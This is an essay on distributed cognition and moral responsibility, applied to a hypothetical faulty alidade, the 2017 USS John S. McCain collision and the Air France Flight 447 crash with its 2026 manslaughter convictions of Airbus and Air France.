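Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, argues that artefacts can shape moral decisions without being moral agents. In his view, an agent can form intentions and carry them out, and artefacts have no intentions. He discusses the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's example of an ultrasound image that reveals a foetus may have a heart defect. The parents may then have to decide about abortion, which they would not have had to do without the image. Verbeek takes this as evidence that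 moral agency is spread over people and technology. Heersmink accepts that the image deeply influences the decision, but points out that the parents still make it.

Heersmink does accept that a person and a tool can sometimes form a single agent. For example, a blind man may use his cane, or a man with a failing memory his notebook, so easily that he no longer has to think about it. Taking the notebook would then wrong its owner in much the same way as damaging his memory. But Heersmink still holds only the person responsible for what the two do together, because a tool can't experience punishment or respond to the threat of it.

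Hanson argues that suspending a reckless driver's licence punishes the driver and car as a unit by separating them. Heersmink replies that the punishment doesn't matter to the car. Unlike Hanson, he thinks that a system can perform an action when only part of the system is responsible for it.

### A faulty sighting instrument

Heersmink tests his view on the case of a navy ship that hits a rock and sinks after a sailor fails to calibrate the alidade, the telescopic sight for taking bearings. He says that the sailor, the navigator and the captain may share responsibility, depending on the navy's rules. If the alidade malfunctioned instead, he thinks it reasonable to hold none of them responsible, because the accident was beyond human control.

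On the example chart used earlier, either fault could make the church tower's bearing 003 instead of 000 and put its line of position nearly 500 metres from the ship. The same sailors use the same instrument in both cases, so Hanson's extended agency has the same members. But he also requires that someone knew, or should have known, what the consequences might be. The careless sailor meets this requirement, but a sailor whose alidade had a hidden fault does not. The difference in responsibility therefore depends entirely on what people knew or could have found out, and including the alidade in the responsible party doesn't help explain it.

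Heersmink gives a sensible verdict on the careless sailor but dismisses the malfunction too quickly. The plotter on the example chart would have seen a triangle half a mile long and could have asked for another sighting, so the accident might have been avoidable. Someone ashore might also have skipped an inspection. Even if everyone had done their job properly, the captain would still have owed an explanation because he was in command.

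A third version makes the knowledge harder to trace. A technician ashore discovers that one batch of alidades reads three degrees too high but doesn't know which ships have them. The bearing taker knows the serial number of the alidade on his ship but has never heard of the fault. Together they know enough to work out that the ship's bearings are wrong.

### Knowledge that no person can draw on

Heersmink takes a similar example from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. One person knows that either the car is in the garage or Jill has it, and another knows that it isn't in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car, though it follows from what they know together. Heersmink compares this with a study in which a long-married couple try to recall a show from their honeymoon more than 40 years earlier. Because they are talking to each other, one spouse's memory that John Hanson was in it helps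 the other remember the title, *Desert Song*.

The bearing taker and the technician have no such conversation. If the ship runs aground before either has reason to contact the other, their combined knowledge is no more a reason to blame them than the two doctors' combined knowledge was in the earlier example. The technician might still be to blame for not warning every ship that could have one of the alidades, but only because of what the technician knew.

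The manufacturer might also have published a warning, which would make the fault public knowledge in Giere's sense. The navigator could then be to blame for failing to read the warning. Here too, the knowledge matters because a particular person could have used it.

A defender of the distributed reading of the tracing condition could use Knorr Cetina's idea to say that the navy as a whole knew about the fault. That might be a good reason to make the navy pay compensation, but it would not mean that the bearing taker should have known. Under the distributed reading, several people's combined understanding is enough for human control. To support blame as well, its defenders need to explain why knowledge that no person can use should make anyone blameworthy. Giere's account doesn't help them, because he reserves knowledge for people. Knorr Cetina's doesn't either, because it concerns how physicists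 make discoveries rather than who is at fault when something goes wrong.

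## The USS John S. McCain collision and a captain's responsibility

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* turned left across the path of an oil tanker, the *Alnic MC*, in a crowded shipping lane near Singapore. The tanker's bow opened a hole 28 feet wide in the destroyer's side. Ten sailors died in a sleeping compartment that flooded in under a minute, and another 48 were injured. The destroyer's steering and engines were working, but for most of the three minutes before the collision the people on the bridge thought the steering had failed. Somebody had unknowingly moved control of it to the next station.

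The US Navy released its *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* on 1 November 2017. They also cover the destroyer *Fitzgerald*'s fatal collision two months before the *McCain*'s. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) after its own inquiry. Later that year, the ProPublica journalists Miller, Rose and colleagues used a confidential Navy report and interview transcripts to reconstruct what individual sailors had thought was happening.

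### The last five minutes

The ship's touch-screen console had two adjacent stations. A sailor at the helm could control both steering and speed, or leave the speed to a second sailor at the lee helm. The boatswain's mate of the watch supervised them both. The conning officer gave the steering orders, and the officer of the deck was in charge of the ship's safety. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, and his executive officer, or second in command, were also on the bridge.

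At 4:36 a.m., after one of many false alarms, Sanchez ordered the steering into backup manual mode. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, transferring steering to another station required an action at both stations. In backup manual mode, sailors at any station could take control without action at the other, so that they could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. Sanchez preferred this mode because he thought it connected the console more directly to the steering.

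At about 5:19, the captain noticed that the helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to hold the course and adjust the speed at the same time. He ordered a second sailor, Dontrius Mitchell, to take over speed control at the lee helm. Bordeaux was supposed to keep control of the steering.

| Time | What happened | What the crew believed | What the instruments showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | The steering moved to the lee helm and the rudders centred | Bordeaux thought his wheel had stopped working; Mitchell thought he was getting only the speed control | A small box on each screen named the station in control |
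| 5:21 | Bordeaux reported a loss of steering | The officers thought the steering had failed | Rudders centred, both propellers at 87 rpm |
| 5:22:07 | Mitchell slowed the port (left) propeller | He thought he was slowing both | An order of 44 rpm for the port propeller and 87 for the starboard (right) |
| 5:23:01 | Sailors at a backup station in the stern took the steering | They thought they were restoring control | The stern station in control |
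| 5:23:16 | A sailor on the bridge pressed a red override button, which took the steering back | The sailor thought the button sent the steering to the stern | The helm in control |
| 5:23:27 | The stern station took the steering again | The sailor there had not checked the rudder setting | A rudder order of 33 degrees left |
| 5:23:58 | The ships collided | | |

Nobody has established who first transferred control of the steering. Bordeaux, Mitchell and a third sailor all denied touching any control that could have caused the transfer. The NTSB found that it was probably made unilaterally at the lee helm, according to the findings reprinted in PassageMaker.

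Bordeaux's conclusion was understandable. He had been holding the rudders slightly to the right against a current, so the ship began to drift left when they returned to the centre. He turned the wheel a little each way and nothing happened. But the wheel would have had no effect whether the steering had failed or another station had control. To tell the difference, he had to notice a line of green text not much larger than ordinary print.

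The emergency procedure could have restored the steering without anyone working out what had gone wrong. Its first step was to press the red override button, which returns steering control to the station where it is pressed. Bordeaux believed the button would send control to the stern. According to Ralph Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of the two official reports, the officer of the deck told Bordeaux to skip to the next step because she thought the system was already in backup manual mode. It had been a minute earlier, but the transfer to the lee helm had switched it to computer-assisted mode. The NTSB concluded that pressing the button would probably have prevented the collision.

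Then a difference in speed between the two propellers made the turn sharper. The boatswain's mate had moved control of the port propeller to the lee helm, but he had to broadcast the emergency before he could move control of the starboard propeller, more than a minute later. The two controls became unlinked during the transfer. Mitchell remembered ticking the box that links them, but the investigators found that they had stayed separate. The captain's order to slow to 10 knots reached Mitchell through the officer of the deck and the conning officer, according to the Naval Safety Command. None of them noticed that he had slowed only one propeller.

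By the Navy's timeline, the ship turned about 12 degrees in the minute after Bordeaux's report and about 22 degrees in the next, when the propellers were running at different speeds. The captain stared at an indicator that showed the rudders at zero and could not understand why the ship was swinging left. The indicator was correct, and the difference in propeller speed explained the swing. That difference appeared on the propeller speed displays, which NTSB investigators could see from almost anywhere on the bridge of a similar destroyer.

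Studying the bridge team as a whole helps explain why these mistakes lasted so long. On the *Palau*, a bad bearing produced a large triangle on a chart that several experienced people could see. On the *McCain*, the instruments also showed what was wrong, but the officers were looking for a fault in the steering because Bordeaux had reported one. The Navy found that nobody on the bridge questioned his report. Everyone else therefore worked from a junior sailor's mistaken conclusion. The NTSB reached a similar explanation without any theory of distributed cognition, so the theory is useful here but not necessary.

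### Where an understanding of the console existed

Northrop Grumman, which developed the console, presumably knew how one station could take control from another. Navy investigators later wrote that the system had "known vulnerabilities" that nobody had clearly explained to the crews using it. Miller and colleagues don't say who knew of them before the collision.

Some of this knowledge was in the Navy's operating instructions, which gave computer-assisted steering as the normal mode. But Sanchez and two other captains had shared their experience of the troublesome system, and all three thought its automated functions too complex for crowded waters. They settled on backup manual mode, which was common on ships with the same console, but this removed a safeguard that none of them seems to have fully appreciated.

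The instructions were much less helpful about the controls that failed the crew that night. Soule lists what the NTSB found missing:

- The Navy's operating instructions had no steps for moving engine control between bridge stations and no warning about actions that unlink the throttles.
- The technical manual didn't explain how to link the throttles or what the "ganged" (linked) indicator meant.
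- The ship's own procedures didn't explain how to move the steering from one bridge station to another.

A sailor who had read everything available could still have made Mitchell's mistake. The manual on board was also three years out of date.

The crew also could not easily ask an expert. The Navy was short of staff and had waived a requirement for the *McCain* to carry a technician with specialised training on the system. The executive officer told investigators that few of the ship's technicians understood the console, and that they usually dealt with a fault by restarting it. The console had raised 63 alerts that August, most of them about steering. Programmers were waiting in Singapore to examine it once the ship arrived.

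Chief Jeffery Butler, who had to teach the sailors to use the steering console, had himself received between 30 minutes and an hour of instruction. The senior officer responsible for the training standards didn't know the general procedure for moving the steering between stations. According to a Navy summary reproduced in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), nobody on the bridge team, including the captain, had been properly trained to use the console during a steering failure.

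The *McCain* is therefore a difficult case even for the distributed reading of the tracing condition, under which several people can jointly have the understanding that human control requires. The crew's combined knowledge was probably not enough. The designers' knowledge might have filled the gaps, but nobody on the bridge could consult them in three minutes.

### Borrowed sailors and a touch screen

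Mitchell and the boatswain's mate, Anthony Gillilan, had come from the cruiser *Antietam*, which had a different steering system and was under repair after running aground. Navy Times (2017) reported that the borrowed sailors had never officially qualified on the *McCain*'s equipment. The NTSB's later account is more troubling because it describes them as qualified on paper. According to Soule, Sanchez signed Gillilan's qualification card on the day he came aboard and Mitchell's soon afterwards. The ship's qualification standard didn't require anyone to demonstrate a transfer of steering or engine control.

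These arrangements weakened the overlap of knowledge that had protected the *Palau*, where senior sailors had usually done the junior jobs and knew how they went wrong. On the *McCain*, neither Gillilan nor Bordeaux was well placed to correct the other. Gillilan had been a helmsman on another ship, but he had learned the console he was supervising informally from colleagues. Bordeaux had joined the Navy in February and had steered the *McCain* alone only six times.

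Tiredness made matters worse. The 14 people on watch had slept an average of about five hours in the previous 24, and the NTSB found that Mitchell in particular was acutely fatigued.

The NTSB also concluded that the touch screen's design made the crew's errors more likely. In a passage Riviera quotes, it explains that mechanical throttles give the operator immediate feedback through touch. Two levers in different positions would also have made the mismatch easier for others to notice. On the *McCain*, the same information was available on screens, but people had to look for it and know what it meant.

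After the collision, the Navy warned every destroyer that crews using this console could transfer control between stations by accident or lose track of which station had it. It also told captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system, which is what Sanchez had ordered. In 2018 it began requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer the controls. By the end of 2019, it had plans to fit physical throttles and simpler screens on new destroyers and on 32 existing ones over seven years.

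In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight Led to Fatal Ship Collision* (2019), the NTSB recommended written transfer procedures, tests of practical skill, minimum hours of rest, and computer-assisted steering except in emergencies. Together with the Navy's new instructions, these recommendations suggest that Sanchez was right to want two sailors at the console. His mistake was to make the change in backup manual mode, close to other ships, with a crew that had hardly practised it.

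### Who was punished, and on what grounds

In late 2017, the Navy removed Sanchez and his executive officer from their posts. It demoted Bordeaux, cut his pay and put him on probation. It also dismissed or forced out five commanders above Sanchez, including four admirals. Miller and colleagues found no consequences for anyone responsible for developing the console or installing it on ships.

Prosecutors charged Sanchez with negligent homicide and hazarding a vessel, but withdrew both charges as part of a plea agreement, according to Task & Purpose's *McCain Skipper Was Fined After Accepting Responsibility For The Collision That Killed 10 Sailors*. In May 2018, he pleaded guilty to what CNN (2018) describes as negligent dereliction of duty resulting in death. The court gave him a letter of reprimand and took $6,000 of his pay, and he agreed to request retirement.

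Butler pleaded guilty to dereliction a day earlier. USNI News' *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* (2018) reports that he admitted training the bridge sailors inadequately. He was also charged with failing to properly understand the console himself. He asked the judge to let him keep his rank, which he said was worth another $200,000 in retirement pay, but the judge refused. Butler, who had an hour's training on the system, may therefore have lost far more money from his sentence than Sanchez, the captain, although Sanchez had also lost his command.

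The Navy's report states that "the responsibility of the Commanding Officer for his or her ship is absolute" and, two sentences later, that "no single person bears full responsibility" for the collision. The two statements are compatible if "absolute" means that a captain cannot transfer the responsibility to somebody else. Article 0802 of Navy Regulations takes this view. It says that a commanding officer may delegate authority but remains responsible for the safety of the whole command. Other people can also be responsible for the same accident without reducing the captain's responsibility.

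Sanchez's conviction had a narrower basis. According to the charges, he failed to ensure safe navigation, set a proper watch, take control during a system failure and follow standing orders (Navy Times, 2018). He could have done most of these things without knowing how the touch screen worked.

Setting a proper watch is the clearest example. For narrow channels, the Navy uses a larger, more specialised team called the Sea and Anchor Detail. Sanchez planned to call it at 6:00, although the ship entered the busy channel at 5:20. He had heard how exhausted the *Fitzgerald*'s crew had been before its collision and wanted his own sailors to have another hour of rest. But he knew about the traffic, and his navigator, operations officer and executive officer had all recommended calling the team earlier. The Navy judged that the collision would have been unlikely if the larger team had been in place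 well before the ship entered the channel.

The captain's standing orders also required a radio warning to nearby ships if the steering failed. Nobody gave one, and the NTSB found that this deprived the tanker's master of information he needed. Ordering that call required no knowledge of the console.

The case for blaming Sanchez over the throttles is much weaker. He had no reason to expect that moving the controls would unlink them, and the manuals would not have told him. He was still responsible for the ship while this was happening because he was its captain. He told the court, "I am ultimately responsible and stand accountable", according to Stars and Stripes. Someone can accept responsibility in those terms without claiming that he understood, or even could have understood, every cause of the accident.

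### A duty to assemble understanding

Sanchez's responsibility could rest on his duty to make sure that his team knew enough to operate the ship and that this knowledge would reach whoever needed it in time. This duty involved more than merely holding the post of captain, but it didn't require him to know the console himself, since a captain can find out whether the helmsmen can do their job without being the best helmsman aboard.

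Sanchez could have ordered an hour of drills in open water, having the team split the controls, link the throttles and recover from a pretended loss of steering. The last exercise would have revealed what the red button did, because the screen would have shown which station gained control. Bordeaux could remember practising the split only once or twice, and Sanchez could have discovered that his crew was out of practice even without an up-to-date manual. He also should not have signed qualification cards that didn't cover whether a sailor could transfer the controls.

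The best defence of responsibility by office is that a captain can order drills, refuse to qualify a sailor, send for a specialist or keep the ship out of a crowded channel until the crew is ready, and no helmsman can do all this. A captain who must answer for the result, whoever makes the mistake, also has a strong reason to look for gaps in the team's knowledge. A rule that held people responsible only for what they knew would reward a captain for avoiding awkward questions.

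The defence depends on the captain having enough power to carry out the duty. Sanchez didn't choose the console, write its manual or decide that the ship could sail without a trained technician. He had reported the console's problems and was taking the ship to people who could examine it. He could have trained his crew better with what he had, but no drill could guarantee to reveal every weakness in a complicated system. Punishing him for weaknesses that better training would not have revealed would mean punishing him for what he could not reasonably have known.

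That objection is strong against criminal punishment but weaker against removal from command. The Navy can remove a captain because it no longer trusts him with other people's lives, even if it can't prove how much he should have known. A criminal conviction condemns him for something he did or failed to do, so it requires a specific failure he could have avoided. The decision to delay the larger watch team meets that standard, but the unlinked throttles would not.

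Butler's conviction is harder to justify. He knew that he was clearing sailors from the *Antietam* who lacked proper training, and he could have objected. But blaming him for not understanding the console is fair only if someone would have taught him when he asked, and the manuals and the senior officer in charge of training standards had the same gaps. He had a duty to teach others how the console worked, but he had much less power than his captain to get that knowledge himself.

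The same reasoning extends to offices above the captain's. In its case summary, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the NTSB gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to the poor training and procedures. The NTSB does not assign blame, so this finding does not fault any admiral. But whoever waived the requirement for a technician, and whoever approved the console without adequate instructions, had power that Sanchez lacked. If holding people responsible by office is meant to make them assemble understanding, it must also apply to the offices that control the training, the staff and the design.

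Concentrating on the captain can make it harder to understand how the collision happened. According to Task & Purpose's *The Navy Dodged More Terrible Headlines With McCain Skipper's Guilty Plea* (2018), Sanchez's plea spared the Navy from discussing its training and staffing problems in public. A trial might have brought the designers, trainers and senior commanders into one courtroom to explain what each had known about the console.

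## Air France Flight 447 and knowledge spread over crew, airline and manufacturer

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled after ice briefly blocked its speed sensors. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. French judges spent years examining what Air France and Airbus had known about this kind of icing, and in May 2026 an appeal court in Paris convicted both companies of manslaughter.

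France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report on the crash in 2012. Search teams had taken almost two years to find the wreck and its recorders, under about 3,900 metres of water.

### From the iced sensors to the impact

The flight was long enough to need three pilots. The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, began in the left seat while a co-pilot flew from the right. At about 2:00 a.m. Universal Time the captain gave his seat to the second co-pilot, listened to the two co-pilots' briefing and went to rest. The co-pilot in the right seat remained the pilot flying and was also the captain's official relief. The second co-pilot, now the pilot not flying, had 4,479 hours on this type of aircraft, more than twice as many as the captain.

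Both co-pilots expected rough air. The pilot flying warned the cabin crew, and at about 2:08 the other suggested turning slightly left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar. They also slowed slightly and switched on the engine de-icing.

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. That pressure rises with the square of the speed, so when the left speed display fell from about 275 knots to 60, the pressure in the probe had dropped to roughly 5 per cent of its earlier value. The likely cause was ice crystals in the tubes.

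At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of the engines. The flight controls also changed from "normal law", in which the computers block commands that would stall the aeroplane, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. The pilot flying took the controls and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the pilot not flying correctly reported both the loss of airspeed readings ("we've lost the speeds") and the change to alternate law. He then read out messages from the central warning display in no clear order. He noticed they were climbing and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aeroplane kept climbing.

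The speeds came back one display at a time:

| Time | Left display | Standby display | Right display | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Falls from 275 to 60 knots | Falls moments later | Not recorded | Sounds twice, briefly |
| 2:10:36 | Correct again, 223 knots | Wrong | Not recorded | Silent |
| 2:10:51 | Correct | Wrong | Not recorded | Starts to sound continuously |
| About 2:11:06 | Correct, 185 knots | Correct | Correct | Sounding |
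| About 2:11:45 | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Stops after 54 seconds |
| From about 2:12:17 | Valid again | Valid again | Valid again | Restarts |

At 2:10:47 the situation was still manageable, with the nose a little over 6 degrees above the horizon and the aeroplane no longer rolling. Four seconds later the stall warning began. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up again, although recovery from a stall requires lowering it. The adjustable tailplane then moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up and stayed there until the end of the flight.

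For roughly 40 seconds after 2:11:06, all three displays showed the true speed while the aeroplane slowed, reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. At 185 knots, a wing held at the same angle to the air gives about 45 per cent of the lift it gives at 275 knots. But the pilots had just seen the displays show wrong speeds, and they could not tell from the numbers alone that the readings were now correct.

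The captain came back to the cockpit at 2:11:42, about three seconds before the speed readings disappeared and the stall warning stopped. He had not seen the climb or heard most of the warning. The aeroplane was now dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up and its engines near full power.

The stall warning had stopped even though the stall was deeper than before, because the computers treated the measurements behind it as invalid at very low speed. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the measurements became valid and the warning restarted, so the crew heard the alarm in response to the correct action after hearing nothing during the wrong one.

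Neither the captain nor the pilot not flying could easily see what the pilot flying was doing with his sidestick, a small control beside his seat. Less than a minute before the impact, the pilot flying told the captain that he had been holding it back the whole time. The pilot not flying then pushed the nose down, but it was too late to recover. In the last recorded second, the aeroplane's forward and downward speeds were both about 107 knots, and its nose was still 16 degrees above the horizon.

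The BEA concluded that the crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it and never diagnosed the stall. Its 41 safety recommendations covered certification, cockpit design, incident reporting and airline oversight, as well as advice for pilots.

### The claim that the system lost awareness

Accident investigators often say that a pilot "lost situation awareness", meaning that the pilot no longer understood what was happening. Distributed situation awareness is the view that this awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, with each part holding a different piece. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton and colleagues, 2006), an early statement of the view, starts from the assumption that cognitive processes in distributed teamwork occur at the level of the system.

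Salmon, Walker and Stanton, in *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure* (2016), applied the idea to Flight 447. They used the analysis chapter of the BEA's report and a translation of the cockpit voice recording. They divided the events into three phases: until the autopilot disconnected, from then until the captain returned to the cockpit, and from his return until the impact.

The analysts drew a network of concepts for each phase. For example, if the BEA wrote that the pilot flying had mentioned turbulence and the choice of altitude in his briefing, they linked "briefing", "turbulence" and "flight level". They also listed missing concepts, which were information the BEA suggested the pilots or cockpit systems should have had. One analyst made the first networks, a second helped to revise them, and a third coded the report independently. The third agreed with the other two on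 91 per cent of the concepts in the networks and 75 per cent of the missing ones.

Before the autopilot disconnected, the missing information included the fact that the probes were freezing, the co-pilots' roles while the captain rested, and any instructions from him for crossing the storm zone. In the second phase, it included the reason for the disconnection, the control inputs of the pilot flying, and the fact that the aircraft had stalled. The warning display at first showed no message about the airspeed readings, and it did not show the procedure to follow when they were lost. When the captain returned, the crew still had not worked out what was wrong.

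Salmon and colleagues trace these gaps to failed "transactions", or exchanges between parts of the system. Of their 15 examples, ten are exchanges that never happened, such as the pilot flying not saying what he was trying to do. In two others, the equipment supplied wrong or confusing information, and in another two, the pilots misunderstood the stall warning. In the last, the co-pilots gave the captain an incomplete account. Seven of the failures involve only people, seven involve people and equipment, and one, in which the probes passed a false speed to the cockpit computers, involves only equipment.

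They conclude that the system of crew, cockpit and aeroplane lost awareness, rather than the crew alone. This part of their case is well supported. "Pilot error" is a poor description of an accident in which the sidesticks did not show one pilot's inputs to the other and the stall warning shut off during a stall. Their approach also suggests a practical remedy, which is to design sidesticks that let each pilot feel or see what the other is doing.

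Salmon and colleagues go further when they write that systems lose situation awareness, "not the individuals working within them". Their evidence can't establish this, because the list of missing concepts comes from the BEA's judgments about what the pilots did not know. They arrange those judgments more usefully, but the pilots' ignorance is still among them. They also accept that nobody involved in the accident or the investigation has checked the networks.

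Another difficulty is that their networks begin as the aeroplane enters the storm zone and contain almost nothing from the airline's or the manufacturer's offices. Much of the reason the crew didn't know how to respond to iced probes lies in the years before the flight.

### Whether equipment can be aware

Mica Endsley, whose account of situation awareness is the best known, defines it as something that happens in a person, who perceives the relevant facts, comprehends them and projects what will happen next. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), she rejects the idea of distributed situation awareness. She argues that data in a display or a report are not awareness, because objects aren't aware of anything.

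She is plainly right about some of the wording in the Flight 447 analysis, in which the probes and the cockpit systems "lost awareness" of the airspeed. A Pitot tube is never aware of the speed, even when it works. But the explanation doesn't depend on that phrase. The tubes stopped measuring the airspeed correctly, and the computers passed on the wrong speeds.

The defenders' main reply is practical. Salmon, Walker and Stanton's *Broken components versus broken systems* points out that researchers can't see inside a pilot's head but can follow what people and equipment pass to one another. On this account, it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine holds a piece of information, as long as it reaches the right place in time.

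The words "alternate law" are a good test of this reply. Salmon and colleagues list the change of law among the things the crew did not know, and suggest that the pilot flying may have believed the aeroplane could not stall. Yet the pilot not flying had mentioned alternate law aloud within seconds, so the information was available in the cockpit. Whether either man concluded that the aeroplane could now stall is a question about comprehension, which Endsley's account covers. A record of exchanges shows where to look, but explaining this moment also requires some account of what each pilot understood.

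The safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2015) objects to the term for a different reason. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, he warns that investigators and courts now accuse practitioners of losing situation awareness, as if the phrase named a cause. He thinks his own profession helped make this possible. Flight Safety Australia's *Human and other factors* describes the circular reasoning that worries him. We say that a pilot lost awareness because he was complacent, but our only evidence that he was complacent is that he lost awareness.

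For Flight 447, the circular explanation would be that the crew crashed because they had lost awareness of the stall, and that we know they had lost it because they crashed. The BEA's account avoids this circularity because it rests on separate evidence, including what the pilots said and how they moved the controls. Even so, a finding that they failed to diagnose the stall doesn't explain why they failed, and readers can easily mistake it for a judgment of the pilots.

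Salmon and colleagues agree with much of this but want to keep the concept and apply it to systems. They explain a system's loss of awareness by saying that awareness is an emergent property, and that we know this because it does not reduce to individual cognition. This is little more informative than the circular explanation it replaces, since it would be equally true of a system that lost no awareness. The explanation in their Flight 447 study comes from particular facts, such as the hidden sidestick inputs.

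They also rewrite a courtroom scene by Dekker in which a lawyer questions a doctor whose patient has died. A combination of drugs had harmed the same patient 18 years earlier in another state. The doctor answers that the information was somewhere in the system but never reached him. The lawyer then calls the next 14 witnesses, from the computer programmer to the chief executive, together as "the system", and the jury is asked what it can learn for the future.

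The doctor's answer may be a good defence, if he had no reasonable way to find the old record. But the jury has stopped asking whether anyone is to blame. To answer that, it would have to consider each of the 14 witnesses and find out who had known about the reaction, who should have recorded it, and who could have sent the record on. Salmon and colleagues say that their approach "sits squarely on the side of the human operator". That may be a fair correction to investigations that look only at the cockpit, but a court can't adopt a method that favours one side from the start.

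### What others knew about the icing

The industry already knew that ice could form in the probes. An AP investigation found that Airbus had known since at least 2002 of problems with the type of probe on the aeroplane that crashed, according to the agency's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty verdict* (2026). The probes were still in use in 2009.

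*Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Paris appeal court's list of the faults it found, is the most detailed public account of who knew what. Air France and Airbus both dispute the court's conclusions.

Air France had safety reports from its own crews, who in 2008 and 2009 repeatedly flew into ice crystals that blocked the probes at high altitude. The court found that the airline handled these reports badly and set up no working process for passing on the lessons. A pilot who had already experienced the failure might have been able to tell colleagues what it looked like, what to do and how soon the airspeed readings returned.

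Airbus could compare incidents across airlines. It rated the failure as "major", one step below "hazardous". The Cour d'appel de Paris held that this rating was too low and had consequences for the regulator, the European Aviation Safety Agency. With a higher rating, the agency could have ordered changes to procedures and training, or the aeroplane could have been grounded. The regulator's power to act therefore depended partly on a judgment by the company it regulated.

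Salmon and colleagues think the pilots, too, would have been aware of the problem of probe icing, though the two co-pilots did not discuss the risk that night. The captain's training record in the BEA's report lists a 1997 simulator session on unreliable speeds and flight at 35,000 feet, and another exercise on unreliable speeds in the 2008–2009 training season. Air France had therefore given some training on the subject, but the court objected that training was either missing or unsuited to what happened on Flight 447.

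In the earlier alidade example, the technician who knew of the fault could not tell which ships had it. But Airbus knew which aeroplanes it had built, Air France knew which ones it flew, and both had regular channels for reaching the pilots. The court said Airbus had adequate means of circulating the information and blamed the company for "silences" and delays.

### Acquittal, appeal and conviction

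The French authorities changed position several times. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, and an appeal chamber sent it to trial in May 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. Prosecutors had asked for the acquittals but appealed ten days later. At the second trial, which ran from 29 September to 27 November 2025, they asked for convictions.

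Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), which carries an AFP report, explains that the 2023 court found the companies imprudent and negligent and recognised their civil liability. But the court acquitted them because nobody had shown a certain causal link between these failings and the crash. Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) likewise explains that prosecutors had to prove negligence and then show how it caused the deaths.

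On 21 May 2026 the appeal court reversed the acquittals of Airbus and Air France, convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted. The judges believed the crash could only be understood as a process in which faults accumulated over time.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that four precautions were missing and that each one alone would have given the crew an even chance of reacting correctly. No single omission certainly caused the crash. But if the four chances were independent, all four precautions together would have given the crew about a 94 per cent chance of reacting correctly. The deaths are then much easier to connect with the whole series of omissions than with any one of them, although 94 per cent is still not certainty, and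 the chances would not be independent in a real cockpit.

Of the faults on the court's list, the missing training seems the most convincing cause, because it could have taught the pilots both to recognise the failure and to respond to it almost at once. Two other faults seem less convincing. Airbus had no stall recovery procedure in place before the accident, and the court relied on experts who thought that the aeroplane could still have recovered at 35,000 feet. But a crew has to recognise a stall before it can use a procedure for one, and this crew never did. The pilots also got no message explaining the origin of the failure in its first seconds. Such a message might have calmed them, but the pilot not flying had already said that they had lost the speeds, and he still did not find the right procedure.

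Airbus had argued that the pilots' mistakes broke the causal chain between its conduct and the crash. The Cour d'appel de Paris rejected this and held that each company's negligence had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way. According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, the court also called the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". That is a stronger claim than causation requires. The pilots' inputs were also part of the causal chain, and the companies could be guilty even if a better-prepared or luckier crew would have survived the same failure.

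Both companies said on the day of the judgment that they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. The court reviews questions of law, so it will not retry the events in the cockpit. Airbus (2026) pointed out that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the prosecutors' own earlier position. No ruling from the court had been reported by early October 2026, and the convictions are not final.

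### Knowledge, people and duties in the judgment

A court could use the scattered knowledge about icing to decide guilt in three different ways. It could combine everything anyone in a company knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge. It could look for individuals who knew enough to act. Or it could ask what the company had a duty to find out, teach and pass on.

The appeal court mainly faulted the two companies for failing in their duties. It blamed Airbus for underestimating the failure and not informing the airlines, and Air France for not training its crews or learning from their reports. Knowledge matters to all of these findings, because a duty to warn about icing arises only once somebody has reason to think it is dangerous. But each company had received several reports of lost airspeed readings at high altitude, and any one of them described the hazard, so the court did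 not need to combine fragments that meant nothing separately.

The finding about Air France's reports comes closest to a claim about distributed knowledge. The airline's crews had the experience and its offices had the paperwork, but the pilots of Flight 447 had too little of either. The court faulted the airline for lacking a process that would have turned the reports into something a pilot could use. It did not infer that the airline understood the danger and ignored it. Sanchez had a similar duty to make information usable on the *McCain*, but an airline carries it out through departments and for thousands of pilots.

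People carry out a company's duties, however, so somebody must have rated the failure as "major" or filed a safety report without following it up. Under article 121-2 of the French penal code, a company is criminally liable for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. In a separate case about a public body, the Cour de cassation (2024) accepted that an appeal court could look under this article for a fault by the governing body or representative that had acted for it. The published list of faults in the Flight 447 case names only "Airbus" and "Air France", not any individual.

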